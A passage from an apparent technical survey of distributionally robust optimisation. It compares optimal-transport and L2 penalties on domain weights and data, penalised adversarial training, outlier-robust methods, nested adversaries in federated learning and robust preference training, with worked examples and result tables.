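The approximation is good when the penalty is strong, but near the threshold it badly understates the worst case because it holds the slope constant.

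Gao and colleagues show that a hard limit on the second-order Wasserstein distance adds the radius times the root mean square of the gradients, rather than the mean square that a penalty adds. Similarly, for the L2 distance on domain weights, a penalty adds the variance of the domain losses and a hard limit adds their standard deviation.

With x² as the loss and a radius of √ρ, the gradient term is 2√(mρ), and the worst case exceeds the average loss plus this term by exactly ρ. If the radius shrinks as 1/√n with dataset size n, this error shrinks as 1/n. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) relies on a general result with the same error rate to replace the adversary with a gradient term, so that Wasserstein DRO becomes practical for aligning language models.

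Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, compare the conditions behind many of these results. Strong duality holds widely, but exact equivalence to regularisation needs more specific assumptions about the loss. Without that equivalence, one has to run the search for each example, which *Scenario-based Regularization* (2025) notes can be a difficult optimisation problem.

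### Penalised adversarial training

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, found a condition under which the search is easy even for a neural network. They were addressing *adversarial examples*, images that a network misclassifies after changes people barely notice. The usual defence was adversarial training, which finds a harmful change to each image within a fixed distance and trains on the altered image. In DRO terms, using the same fixed distance for every image puts a hard limit on the Wasserstein distance of infinite order. Sinha and colleagues penalised distance instead, so the adversary moves an example farther where the loss is steeper.

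The algorithm draws a training example zᵢ and uses gradient ascent on z, starting from zᵢ, to increase ℓ(z) − λc(z, zᵢ). The model then takes an ordinary training step on the altered example. In the image experiments, the transport cost c is squared Euclidean distance, and it is infinite if the label changes.

Gradient ascent can get stuck on a minor peak, so the method needs a guarantee that the objective has only one peak. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs changes by at most L per unit of distance. The loss then curves upward by at most L, while the penalty, λ times the squared distance, curves upward by 2λ. If λ is above L/2, the objective is strongly concave and gradient ascent finds its single peak. For x², L is 2, so λ has to be above 1, the same threshold at which the worst case became finite. Sinha and colleagues give a stricter condition, roughly λ above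 L, because they assume only that the cost curves upward by at least 1.

The condition fails for networks with ReLU activations, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The gradient can jump where a ReLU's input crosses zero, so no finite L exists. Finding the worst change to an input is NP-hard for such networks, so Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth activations.

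The curvature of the squared distance also prevents the jumps seen with OT penalties on domain weights. The adversary can move an example slightly farther, so a small change in the model changes the altered example only slightly. As a result, the average squared gradient of the training objective shrinks as 1/√T over T steps, the usual rate for non-convex training. Errors in the inner search add a term to the bound that more training steps don't remove.

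### The robustness certificate

Sinha and colleagues also show how to bound a trained model's loss under shifts in the data. With high probability, for every distribution within an OT cost of ρ from the *true* data distribution, the expected loss is at most

λρ + the penalised worst case on the training data + a sampling error.

This works because every λ gives an upper bound on the worst case, so a model trained with one λ has a certificate for every ρ. The certificate is tightest when ρ equals the average transport cost of the adversary's changes to the training data. With the linear loss 2x and λ = 1, every point moves by 1, so the average cost is 1. The table leaves out the sampling error and shows how far each quantity is above the average loss.

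| Budget ρ | True worst case | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |

The certificate's weak point is the sampling error, which grows with model complexity. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that this error may be too large for security-critical uses, and they omit it from their certificate plots. Because the certificate bounds an average loss, it also can't rule out a large error on a particular image.

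They tested the method on the MNIST digits, using a small convolutional network with smooth activations. With a penalty strength λ of about 0.37, the inner objective was strongly concave for 98% of the training images, so the condition behind the guarantee failed for the rest. All the methods they compared, including ordinary training, classified at least 99% of unaltered test images correctly. Penalised training matched or beat the other defences against changes too small to notice, but did worse against large ones. This is expected from the theory, because protection against large changes needs a small λ, but the concavity condition needs a large one.

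*Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a survey, also describes the method as limited to moderate robustness for smooth losses. The work now matters mostly for its formulation and certificate, since MNIST is a very easy test by current standards. Later methods often avoid a separate search for each example, for instance by using gradient penalties or, in 2026, learned transport maps.

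### How domain moves bound data moves

The two kinds of OT penalty are directly related if the cost matrix M comes from the data. Let D₁, …, D_K be the data distributions of the domains, and let Mⱼᵢ be the OT cost of turning Dⱼ into Dᵢ. The training distribution is then the mixture Σⱼ qⱼDⱼ, and reweighting the domains changes it to Σᵢ pᵢDᵢ. As with Delon and Desolneux's Gaussian mixtures, the data-level cost of this change is never more than the domain-level cost:

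OT(Σⱼ qⱼDⱼ, Σᵢ pᵢDᵢ) ≤ Σⱼ Σᵢ PⱼᵢMⱼᵢ,

where P is the cheapest plan for moving the domain weights from q to p.

To prove this, take the cheapest coupling πⱼᵢ between the data of each pair of domains. Blanchet and Murthy note that such a coupling exists under mild conditions on the cost. Now combine the couplings, using the weights in P, into one plan for the data:

π = Σⱼ Σᵢ Pⱼᵢ πⱼᵢ.

The data that this plan moves from domain j has total weight Σᵢ Pⱼᵢ = qⱼ and distribution Dⱼ, so the plan starts from the first mixture. By the same argument, it ends at the second, so it is a valid transport plan between the two. Each coupling πⱼᵢ has transport cost Mⱼᵢ, so the plan's total cost is Σⱼ Σᵢ PⱼᵢMⱼᵢ. The optimal transport cost between the mixtures is therefore at most this sum.

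The entries of M must be costs, not their roots. Suppose two domains each consist of a single point, 10 apart, and 1% of the weight moves from one to the other. With squared distance as the ground cost, the OT cost is 1, and so is its square root, the second-order Wasserstein distance. If M contained the distance, 10, instead of the squared distance, 100, the domain-level cost would be only 0.1, which is below both.

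The inequality means that a data-level adversary can make any change that a domain-level adversary can, with the same penalty or a smaller one. For the same λ, its penalised worst case is therefore at least as high, so a model with a low data-level worst case is also protected against domain reweighting under this M.

Suppose one hospital has data points at 1 and 3, a second has points at 2 and 4, and the loss is x². With equal prior weights, the average loss is 7.5. The optimal transport plan from the first hospital's data to the second's moves each point by 1, so M is 1 with squared distance as the cost. At λ = 2, the domain-level adversary moves all the weight to the second hospital, and the penalised worst case is 9. The data-level adversary doubles every value, which raises the penalised worst case to 15 but places points at 6 and 8, where neither hospital has data. This higher worst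 case is worth guarding against only if such values could occur in use.

The bound can also be useless if the ground cost forbids changing labels. If two hospitals have different disease rates, turning one hospital's data into the other's requires changing some patients' labels, so M is infinite between them. With only these two hospitals, neither OT adversary can shift weight from one to the other, but an L2 adversary can.

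With three hospitals, the domain-level cost can be infinite while the data-level cost is finite. Suppose the disease rates are 10%, 20% and 30%, and weight moves from the middle hospital in equal parts to the other two. The overall disease rate stays the same, so the data-level adversary can make this change without altering any label, but the domain-level adversary can't because M is infinite for both moves. A finite cost for changing labels would make the domain-level cost finite too, but the exact equivalence with regularised logistic regression would no longer hold.

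## Which shifts each penalty covers and misses

A penalty on domain weights changes how heavily each mixture of domains is penalized, but it doesn't add new mixtures. The loss on any mixture is a weighted average of the domain losses, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Sagawa and colleagues define Group DRO's uncertainty set as exactly these mixtures, and replacing L2 with OT doesn't change the set. The adversary has to change the data to reach a distribution outside it.

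Suppose each scan in the running example has a brightness equal to its hospital's position, and a fifth hospital opens at position 5. The new hospital lies between C at 2 and D at 10, but it isn't a mixture of them, because mixing C and D in the ratio 5 to 3 gives an average brightness of 5 but no scan at 5. An OT penalty on domain weights depends on the hospitals' positions, but its adversary can only reweight existing scans, so it can't produce a scan at 5. A data-level adversary can produce one by raising the brightness of C's scans by 3.

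The table applies the three penalties to five kinds of shift.

| Shift | L2 on domain weights | OT on domain weights | OT on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known domain becomes more common | Covered; only the size of the change matters | Covered; cheap if the weight comes from nearby domains | Possible, but usually expensive |
| A new domain lies outside every mixture | Missed | Missed | Covered if it is close to the training data |
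| Inputs change slightly | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| One domain has corrupted data | The adversary favours it if its loss is high | The adversary favours it if it is nearby or its loss is very high | The adversary treats corrupted examples as real |
| Labels change while inputs do not | Covered only as far as the domains already disagree | The same, if moves between those domains have a finite cost | Covered only if changing a label has a finite cost |

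### Known and new domains

The two penalties on domain weights protect against different changes in those weights. For any weights p, the loss is at most the penalised worst case plus the penalty for moving to p. The next table compares this bound for L2 at λ = 4 and OT at λ = 0.5, which move the same amount of weight in the hospital example.

| Change in the mix | Actual loss | L2 bound | OT bound |
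|---|---|---|---|
| D grows to half, the others shrink equally | 2.67 | 2.92 | 3.38 |
| All of A's weight goes to B | 2.25 | 3.00 | 2.38 |

L2 gives the tighter bound when the remote hospital grows, and OT when patients move between neighbours.

A data-level adversary can also make D more common, by turning other hospitals' scans into D's. But with squared distance as the transport cost, the penalty is 64λ for moving a scan from C to D and 0.01λ for brightening it by 0.1. A λ low enough to permit the move from C to D would also permit drastic changes to every scan. Sagawa and colleagues describe Group DRO's uncertainty set as wider than the usual ball around the training data, but with fewer degrees of freedom.

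The differences between training domains can suggest how far the adversary should shift the data to prepare for a new domain. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains with Wasserstein Distributional Robustness under Limited Source Knowledge* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) builds a separate uncertainty set for each class of image. Each set is centred on a *Wasserstein barycentre*, the distribution with the smallest average distance to that class's distributions in the training domains. The set's radius is the distance from the barycentre to the farthest of those distributions.

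On VLCS, an image dataset with five classes, these sets were too large. For every pair of classes, the sum of the two radii exceeded the distance between the centres, so the sets overlapped and a single distribution could belong to either class. The researchers therefore made the adversary keep the classes a minimum distance apart. In the version they solve, the adversary only redistributes probability among the points that make up the barycentres, which lie between training examples. It can produce distributions outside the mixtures, but only by interpolating between domains.

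### Perturbed inputs and changed labels

Reweighting protects against a slight change to the inputs only if some training domain already contains that change, as with Qian and colleagues' noisy copies of pet photographs. A data-level OT penalty is designed for slight input changes, but the usual method, which searches separately from each example, becomes less reliable as it moves examples farther. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method incurs more transport cost than necessary unless the adversary is severely restricted.

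For example, suppose the search moves one example from 0 to 3 and another with the same label from 2 to 1, because each gets stuck at a local peak of the loss. The squared distances add up to 9 + 1 = 10. Moving the first to 1 and the second to 3 produces the same two altered examples with a total of only 1 + 1 = 2. If an adversary is optimal, swapping destinations like this can't lower its total, a property called *cyclical monotonicity*.

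Changes in the relationship between inputs and labels are harder to cover. In Mohri and colleagues' example, two domains have identical inputs, but the label is always 1 in one domain and is 1 half the time in the other. Reweighting the domains can make the frequency of label 1 anything from 1/2 to 1, so it can't cover a shift to 1/3. If the relationship is the same in every domain, it is the same in every mixture, and neither an L2 nor an OT penalty on the weights can represent a change in it.

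A data-level adversary can also change labels if the ground cost of doing so is finite. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) sets the ground cost to the distance between the features, plus a fixed amount κ if the labels differ. That paper uses a hard limit instead of a penalty. Under a penalty of strength λ, with the features fixed, the adversary would change a label whenever this raised the loss by more than λκ. For logistic loss with two classes, the increase equals the log-odds that the model gives the correct label. The adversary therefore changes the labels the model is most confident about, and raising the log-odds beyond λκ increases the worst-case loss. At λκ = 1, this discourages giving the correct label a probability above 0.73.

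That is reasonable protection against scattered labelling errors, but a poor model of a new diagnostic guideline, because the guideline would mostly change the labels of borderline patients.

### When every training loss is near zero

Both penalties can miss even a shift inside the mixtures if the network is large enough to fit every training example. Suppose every domain's loss is below 0.01. With an L2 penalty at λ = 4, no weight moves by more than 0.0025. With an unsmoothed OT penalty at λ = 0.5, the weights stay at the prior unless two domains are less than 0.02 apart. Removing the penalty doesn't help much either.

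Sagawa and colleagues tested this on the waterbirds, the celebrity photographs and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" often accompany contradictions, and the smallest group contains examples where the second sentence has a negation but follows from the first. Each cell gives worst-group test accuracy, first with average-loss training and then with Group DRO.

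| Regularisation | Waterbirds | Celebrities | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong weight decay | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% | No benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

With standard regularisation, the networks fitted at least 99% of the training examples in the worst group, and Group DRO brought little or no benefit on two of the three tasks. It did help on the third, the waterbirds task, but the paper's discussion does not address this exception. Perhaps the adversary influenced training there before the losses vanished.

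Stronger weight decay and early stopping both keep a model from fitting the training data perfectly. When training minimises average loss, the remaining errors fall mostly on small groups, which contribute little to the average. This is why regularisation alone made the image results worse. Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst-performing group instead, so errors are less concentrated in the small groups.

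Models also generalise worse on small groups. With strong weight decay, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points in the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 in the largest. Adding C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a tuned constant, makes the adversary put more weight on small groups. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

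Much of the gain on images doesn't require an adversary. Sagawa and colleagues also trained with equal weight on every group, which is the limit a penalised adversary with equal prior weights approaches as λ grows. After similar tuning, equal weights reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst waterbirds group, against 91.4% for Group DRO, and 83.3% against 88.9% on the worst group of celebrity images. But fixed weights stay the same even when one group is harder to fit than another, and on MultiNLI they reached only 64.8% on the worst group, below average-loss training at 66.4% and Group DRO at 77.7%.

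Later theory supports the pessimistic findings above. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) shows that overparameterised models trained with repeated reweighting of the examples end up close to the model that average-loss training produces. Domain weights also reweight examples, so changing the penalty on them shouldn't avoid this result.

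The experimental results are more encouraging. *STaR-DRO* (2026) applies a robust reweighting method to a three-billion-parameter language model. Stronger weight decay improved results across the groups and narrowed the spread of their losses, consistent with the findings of Sagawa and colleagues. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) shows that larger pretrained models often do better in the worst group once training balances the classes, so size alone isn't the problem. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) attributes most of the benefit of retraining only a network's last layer to better group balance, which class balancing partly achieves by accident. Explicit group balancing still brought consistent gains.

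A data-level adversary can still raise the loss of a network that fits every training image, because the loss may be high at nearby points. Sagawa and colleagues note that the Wasserstein method of Sinha and colleagues keeps the training loss from vanishing. But the method doesn't solve the waterbirds problem, because replacing a water background with land changes far more of the image than a penalty tuned for slight perturbations would allow.

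### Unrealistic worst cases

The freedom to create new examples also leads to the main objection to data-level OT, which is that the adversary can create unrealistic ones. Real images occupy a thin, curved region, often called a *manifold*, within the space of possible pixel values. Euclidean distance is measured along straight lines through that space, so penalizing it doesn't keep the adversary near the manifold. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Data Geometry*, argue that the worst case then tends to consist of examples that could never occur, and that defending against them pulls the model away from the true relationship between inputs and labels.

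Geometric Wasserstein DRO links each training example to its k nearest neighbours and lets weight flow only along these links. Weight flows from the example with the lower loss to the one with the higher loss, at a rate proportional to the loss gap and to the weight of the lower-loss example. A small entropy term spreads the weight out. The adversary runs this flow for a fixed number of steps, which stands in for a radius.

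The method moves weight between individual examples without changing the examples themselves. This answers the objection because the worst case can't contain impossible images, but the method also loses the main advantage of a data-level adversary, which is that it can produce new images.

Liu and colleagues tested it on a regression problem with 10,000 training points. A misleading feature rises with the target in 95% of the training points, but falls as the target rises in the other 5% and in all the test data. A second version adds errors to the targets of 20 training points. They also tested it on coloured digits, where 20% of the labels are wrong and the link between colour and label reverses at test. The regression columns give root-mean-squared error.

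| Method | Majority group | Test, strongest shift | Same test, 20 wrong targets | Coloured digits, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.339 | 0.888 | 0.876 | 11.6% |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.339 | 0.890 | 0.877 | 33.5% |
| Chi-squared DRO | 0.411 | 0.755 | 0.845 | 42.0% |
| KL DRO | 0.370 | 0.724 | 0.861 | 28.7% |
| Geometric Wasserstein DRO | 0.493 | 0.496 | 0.550 | 69.6% |

The geometric method loses accuracy on the majority but gains much more on the shifted data. It is also less affected by the wrong targets. KL and chi-squared adversaries can move weight to an isolated noisy point from anywhere, while the geometric method's adversary has to move it through the point's neighbours.

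The tests suit the method, however, because the minority group is already in the training data and, in the regression problem, the test points lie on the same manifold as the training data. The results also depend on k. At k = 100, links join the two groups and the error under the strongest shift rises from 0.496 to 0.683. If every example is linked to every other and the limit on transport disappears, the method becomes KL DRO.

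An older approach keeps the data-level adversary but learns its ground cost. *Data-Driven Optimal Transport Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Blanchet, Kang and colleagues, 2017) learns a matrix Λ that keeps neighbours with the same label close together and pushes examples with different labels apart. Moving x to x′ then costs (x − x′)ᵀΛ(x − x′). In linear regression with a diagonal Λ, the coefficient norm in the worst-case loss becomes √(Σ βᵢ²/Λᵢᵢ). With β = (3, 4), raising the first feature's Λᵢᵢ from 1 to 4 lowers the norm from 5 to 4.27, so the model can rely more on that feature.

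This helps if the features that separate the training labels still separate them in deployment. In the waterbirds example, the background separates most of the labels, so the learned cost function could assign a high transport cost to changing the background, even though the model needs to withstand that change. A matrix only stretches and rotates the space, so following a curved manifold requires measuring distance after a nonlinear transformation of the data, which Blanchet and colleagues also allow.

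Generative models offer another way to keep the worst case realistic. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) treats the adversary as a learned map that turns ordinary samples into harmful ones, so that people can inspect the worst case. But the map can still produce samples that lie off the data manifold. *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Li and Jin, 2026) restricts the adversary to distributions that a chosen family of generators can produce, and limits the Sinkhorn divergence between those distributions and the original generator's output.

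In one experiment, a robot had to reach a goal among pedestrians whose paths came from a trained generator. The experiment used 200 tasks from 50 scenes.

| Adversary | Collisions | Near misses | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 106 | 200 |
| KL, reweights generated paths | 14 | 90 | 200 |
| Wasserstein, moves paths freely | 34 | 72 | 142 |
| Restricted to the generator family | 11 | 55 | 195 |

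The Wasserstein adversary made the robot less safe and less likely to arrive, which supports Liu and colleagues' objection. The difference between 11 and 14 collisions is too small to tell whether the restricted adversary beats KL on that measure, but the drop in near misses is larger. On real retail demand, the restricted adversary's average cost was only 0.8% below that of free Wasserstein moves, so unrealistic worst cases don't always do much harm. The restricted adversary also can't prepare the robot for a new kind of pedestrian behaviour if the generator family can't represent it.

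### Corrupted domains and outliers

The model does better if the adversary does not upweight a domain whose data is corrupted. If D's labels are wrong, the L2 adversary at λ = 4 still gives D three quarters of the weight, whereas under OT at λ = 0.5, D keeps its prior weight of 0.25.

D's distance protects the model only while D's loss is low enough. If that loss rises from 4 to above 5.5, C's weight moves to D, and above 6.5 all the weight moves to D. Wrong labels can produce losses that high because cross-entropy has no upper limit. If the central hospital B has the wrong labels instead, its current loss of 2 is already enough to attract weight.

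Adjusting the losses can help where using distance doesn't. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (2021) subtracts a calibration term from each distribution's loss so that none dominates the maximum. A natural choice for this term is the loss of a model trained on that domain alone. If that loss is 3.5 for D and 0.5 for the other domains, the adjusted losses are 1.5 for B and 0.5 for the rest, and the L2 adversary at λ = 4 gives B 0.44 of the weight and the others 0.19 each. But a large network might fit D's wrong labels perfectly, and D's calibration term, measured on the training data, would then be close to zero.

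Outliers in the training data make the radius hard to choose. If 1% of the examples lie 1,000 units from where they should be, a first-order Wasserstein ball around the training data needs a radius of about 10 to include the clean distribution. That radius also lets the adversary move every clean example by 10 units.

*Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) discards the fraction ε of probability that contributes most to the transport cost before measuring the distance. On its own, this would let the adversary place a fraction ε of the probability arbitrarily far away, so the paper also limits the spread of the adversary's distribution around a robust estimate of the mean.

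Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, object that the adversary chooses which examples to discard. As the radius shrinks to zero, the objective approaches a variant of *conditional value at risk*, the average of the largest losses. Suppose nine examples have a loss of 1 and a corrupted one has a loss of 100. If the adversary may discard one example, it discards a loss of 1, which raises the average from 10.9 to 12. A robust statistical method would remove the 100 instead. The limit on spread counteracts this only if the corrupted examples are far from the mean.

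Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-Robust Distributionally Robust Optimization via Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, replace the fixed fraction with a KL penalty. The adversary may reweight the training examples, subject to this penalty, and then transport them. It could use this added freedom to favour outliers, so the method also subtracts a term that grows with the distance from an estimate of the clean mean. In their classification test, that term multiplies the weight of a typical clean example by about 0.6 and that of an outlier six times as far away by less than a millionth.

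This test uses 100 training examples and multiplies the features of 10% of them by −C while keeping the labels. The table gives classification accuracy.

| C | Ordinary Wasserstein DRO | Nietert and colleagues' method | Unbalanced transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73% | 72% | 92% |
| 10 | 66% | 79% | 93% |
| 30 | 68% | 90% | 96% |
| 100 | 56% | 97% | 95% |

Discarding a fixed fraction works well only when the outliers are very far away. Unbalanced transport works across the whole range of outlier distances, but it depends on the estimate of the clean mean, and Wang and colleagues report that without such prior knowledge it can do worse than ordinary Wasserstein DRO. The distance term would not detect a wrong label on an ordinary input, which is roughly the case C = 1. As with domain weights, distance helps with remote corruption but not with nearby corruption.

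Li and colleagues argue that both methods mix up errors in the training data with changes at deployment, and they treat the two problems separately. For linear models with a suitable loss, the Wasserstein adversary reduces to a norm on the parameters, leaving only averages to estimate from contaminated data, which robust statistics can do. The resulting error grows with √ε, where ε is the fraction of data contaminated. Nietert and colleagues' general bound for the first-order distance instead includes a term √(dε) for d features. With 1% contamination and 100 features, these terms are 0.1 and 1, ignoring constants. Li and colleagues' guarantee requires less than half the data to be corrupted and doesn't extend to deep networks.

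## Penalising domain weights and data shifts together

An adversary that reweights domains can't produce a new scan, and one that moves scans has to pay heavily to make a remote hospital more common. A *nested* formulation allows both changes. An outer player picks the domain weights, and an inner player moves the data within each domain at a transport cost. With the model fixed, they jointly maximise

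Σₖ pₖ Rₖ(θ) − λ D(p, q),

where Rₖ(θ), the *robust loss* of domain k, is the average over its examples zᵢ of

max over z of (ℓ(z) − μₖ c(z, zᵢ)).

Here λ is the penalty strength for changing the weights, and μₖ is the penalty strength for moving data in domain k.

Domain weights are never negative, so the inner player should make every Rₖ as large as possible, whatever weights the outer player picks. The data problem can therefore be solved separately for each domain, as Liu and colleagues prove for hard limits. The best responses derived earlier for domain weights still hold, with Rₖ in place of Lₖ.

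Suppose the four hospitals' losses are still 1, 2, 1 and 4, but small changes to B's scans easily mislead the model. Net of the transport cost, the inner player raises B's loss by 1.5, A's and C's by 0.2, and D's by 0.1. The robust losses are then 1.2, 3.5, 1.2 and 4.1. With an L2 penalty at λ = 8, B's weight rises from 0.25 to 0.375 and D's falls from 0.5 to 0.45. B gains weight because the model's predictions on its scans are fragile, even though B's ordinary loss is only average.

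Nesting doesn't always make the adversary stronger. Suppose both penalties are OT, the ground cost is a plain distance, the domain cost matrix M is computed from the data, and λ equals every μₖ. By the triangle inequality, moving the data straight to its final distribution incurs no larger a penalty than reweighting the domains first and then moving the data within them. A data-level adversary alone could therefore do everything the nested one does. The outer player matters when changing the domain mix should incur a smaller penalty than the data-level cost would impose, for example because the domains are far apart or have different labels.

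### One training step

Konti and colleagues train with three alternating updates:

1. *Perturb the examples.* As in Sinha and colleagues' adversarial training, gradient ascent moves each training example to raise the loss minus the transport penalty.
2. *Update the weights.* The multiplicative update from Group DRO raises the weights of groups whose altered examples have a high average penalised loss.
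3. *Update the model.* It takes a gradient step on the weighted loss of the altered examples.

The transport cost doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so the third step uses the ordinary gradient of the loss at the altered examples. Konti and colleagues put no penalty on the domain weights, which amounts to λ = 0. With an L2 penalty, the second step would also pull the domain weights back towards the prior.

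They tested the method on the Adult dataset, which has records for 47,621 people. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The six groups combine three racial categories with the two income levels. Every education level appeared equally often in the training data, while the test data kept the natural mix of levels. The table gives averages over ten runs of a small neural network. In the first column, every group has equal weight.

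| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 54.7% | 8.2% |
| Wasserstein DRO alone | 51.7% | 2.9% |
| Group DRO alone | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Nested adversary | 71.5% | 61.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from the group weights. About three quarters of the people have the lower income, and each group contains only one income level. A model that always predicts the lower income would score 50% on average and 0% in its worst group, which is close to the first two rows. Group DRO corrects this by giving more weight to the high-income groups. Giving the two income classes equal weight might achieve much of the same improvement, but the comparison doesn't include that baseline. Random guessing would score about 50% in every group, so 61.3% is a modest result.

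The further 5.2 points from moving the data are less certain, because the reported spread across runs is about 6 points for the nested adversary and 4 for Group DRO, and the nested result uses the best of eleven values of μ. A second test gives stronger support. Konti and colleagues varied the share of highly educated people in the test data from 10% to 90%. The nested adversary's worst-group accuracy stayed between 60% and 63%, while Group DRO's was around 40% to 45%.

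The best μ was 0.0001, the smallest they tried. Worst-group accuracy stayed above 58% at every setting, and they conclude that μ needs little tuning. But at the smallest settings, the number of steps may limit the adversary more than the penalty does. If the loss has slope a and the cost is squared distance, the adversary's best move at μ = 0.0001 is a distance of 5,000a. Their algorithm takes 100 steps of size 0.05, which cover only about 5a, so the step count would be the tighter limit for any μ below roughly 0.1.

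### A separate penalty for each client

Liu and colleagues adapt the nested adversary to federated learning, in which clients keep their data and a server combines their models. Their formulation gives each client its own Wasserstein radius, because fewer examples provide a poorer estimate of a client's true distribution. Their algorithm, BiDRO-FedAvg, replaces each radius with a penalty strength μₖ. Like Konti and colleagues, they leave the domain weights unpenalised.

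In each round, the server draws clients at random in proportion to their current weights. Each chosen client takes several training steps, altering every example before using it, and the server averages the resulting models. To update the weights, the server estimates robust losses on a random subset of clients. It uses the averaged model from a randomly chosen step so that the estimate reflects the whole round, not just its end. It then raises the weights of clients with high losses and projects the result onto the set of valid weights.

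The test is a simulation in which six clients represent stages of a market, from emerging to late and volatile. A linear model predicts demand from market maturity, price and advertising. The emerging market supplies 60% of the training examples and the late market only 2.5%, but these shares reverse at deployment. Most clients' features also drift. The table gives the mean squared error at deployment, averaged over ten repetitions. The first results column covers runs in which every client takes part in every step, and the second covers runs in which the methods use the same number of communication rounds.

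| Method | Full participation | Equal rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fixed at training shares | 0.0352 | 0.0321 |
| Adversary reweights clients | 0.0148 | 0.0157 |
| The same, with several local steps | 0.0148 | 0.0146 |
| Adversary also moves data, one penalty for all | 0.0142 | 0.0150 |
| BiDRO-FedAvg, separate penalties | 0.0136 | 0.0133 |

With full participation, reweighting alone accounts for 94% of the drop from 0.0352 to 0.0136. The differences among the last four rows are smaller than the standard deviation across repetitions, which is about 0.002 to 0.003. Each repetition uses the same data for every method, so small differences could still be consistent across repetitions, but the table doesn't give the paired differences.

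Part of the remaining gain may also come from another form of reweighting. With a linear model and squared error, and ignoring the bounds on the data, moving the data multiplies a client's loss by μₖ/(μₖ − s), where s is 1 plus the sum of the squared feature coefficients and lies between 1 and 2 in this simulation. If μₖ is the same for all clients, every loss grows by the same factor, so the worst client stays the worst. Liu and colleagues set μₖ to 9.6 for the emerging market and 5.6 for the late one. This makes the late market's factor 9% to 23% larger than the emerging market's, which pushes the adversary towards the client that dominates deployment. The choice is reasonable because the late market has only 25 training examples. But the separate penalties average 7.3, compared with 8 for the common penalty, so the comparison also changes the adversary's overall strength.

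When the mix of clients doesn't change, the model with fixed weights has the lowest error. Once the mix has moved halfway to the deployment shares, BiDRO-FedAvg becomes the best method with full participation. It also has the lowest error at every level of feature drift tested, including zero, though the mix of clients still shifts in those tests.

### An L2 limit combined with transport

*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, an anonymous ICLR 2026 submission, combines an L2 limit on mixture weights with a Wasserstein limit on the data. It is for cases where the learner has labelled source data but only a few unlabelled examples from the target domain.

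The method draws ten random subsets of the source data and trains a classifier on each. It labels each target image with a weighted mixture of the ten predictions. The adversary can change the mixture weights within an L2 radius of equal weights, and can move each target image's feature vector up to a fixed distance. The weights determine how much each classifier's prediction counts, not how common each domain is.

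In one test, the source data was SVHN's house numbers, and the target was MNIST's handwritten digits, with ten unlabelled images per class. The method reached 87.0% accuracy on the target, compared with 59.6% for a model trained only on the source and 66.8% for the best existing adaptation method tested. Using the existing method to build the ten classifiers raised accuracy to 91.3%. The researchers tuned all the methods on ten labelled target images per class. They also tuned the two radii together, so these results don't separate the effects of the L2 limit and transport.

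The results on waterbirds look even better but are hard to interpret. Accuracy rose from 48.4% to 87.3% when the target was the smallest group, waterbirds on land. Every image in that group has the same label, so a model that always answered "waterbird" would score 100%. The celebrity and coloured-digit tests also use a single group as the target.

### Three levels in preference training

Nested adversaries can also be applied to language models. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or a scoring model has labelled one response as preferred. For each pair, the margin m measures how much more probability the model gives the preferred response, relative to the other response, than a fixed reference model does. The loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), so a larger margin always lowers it.

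Jian and Yang's method, TPO, trains against changes at three levels:

- At the group level, the adversary reweights clusters of examples within a limit on total variation.
- At the prompt level, it moves the prompt's embedding, with half the squared Euclidean distance as the cost. The responses stay the same.
- At the preference level, it can swap the preferred and rejected responses with probability up to ρ.

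A swap raises the loss by exactly the log-odds, here m, as label changes do under logistic loss, so the worst-case loss has an extra term ρ max(m, 0). For ρ below one half, this loss is smallest at a margin of log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is about 2.2 when ρ = 0.1.

The main benchmark uses short social-media texts. The model completes the first few words of a text, and a scoring model scores completions that express fear higher than those that express anger. Each of the four test sets changes the group proportions, replaces words in the prompts with synonyms, reverses the priority of fear and anger, or does all three. The table shows results for a half-billion-parameter model, averaged over the four test sets.

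| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 82.6% | 76.9% |
| Group weights only | 82.7% | 77.6% |
| Prompt changes only | 84.2% | 81.0% |
| Preference swaps only | 83.4% | 78.5% |
| All three (TPO) | 85.2% | 81.6% |

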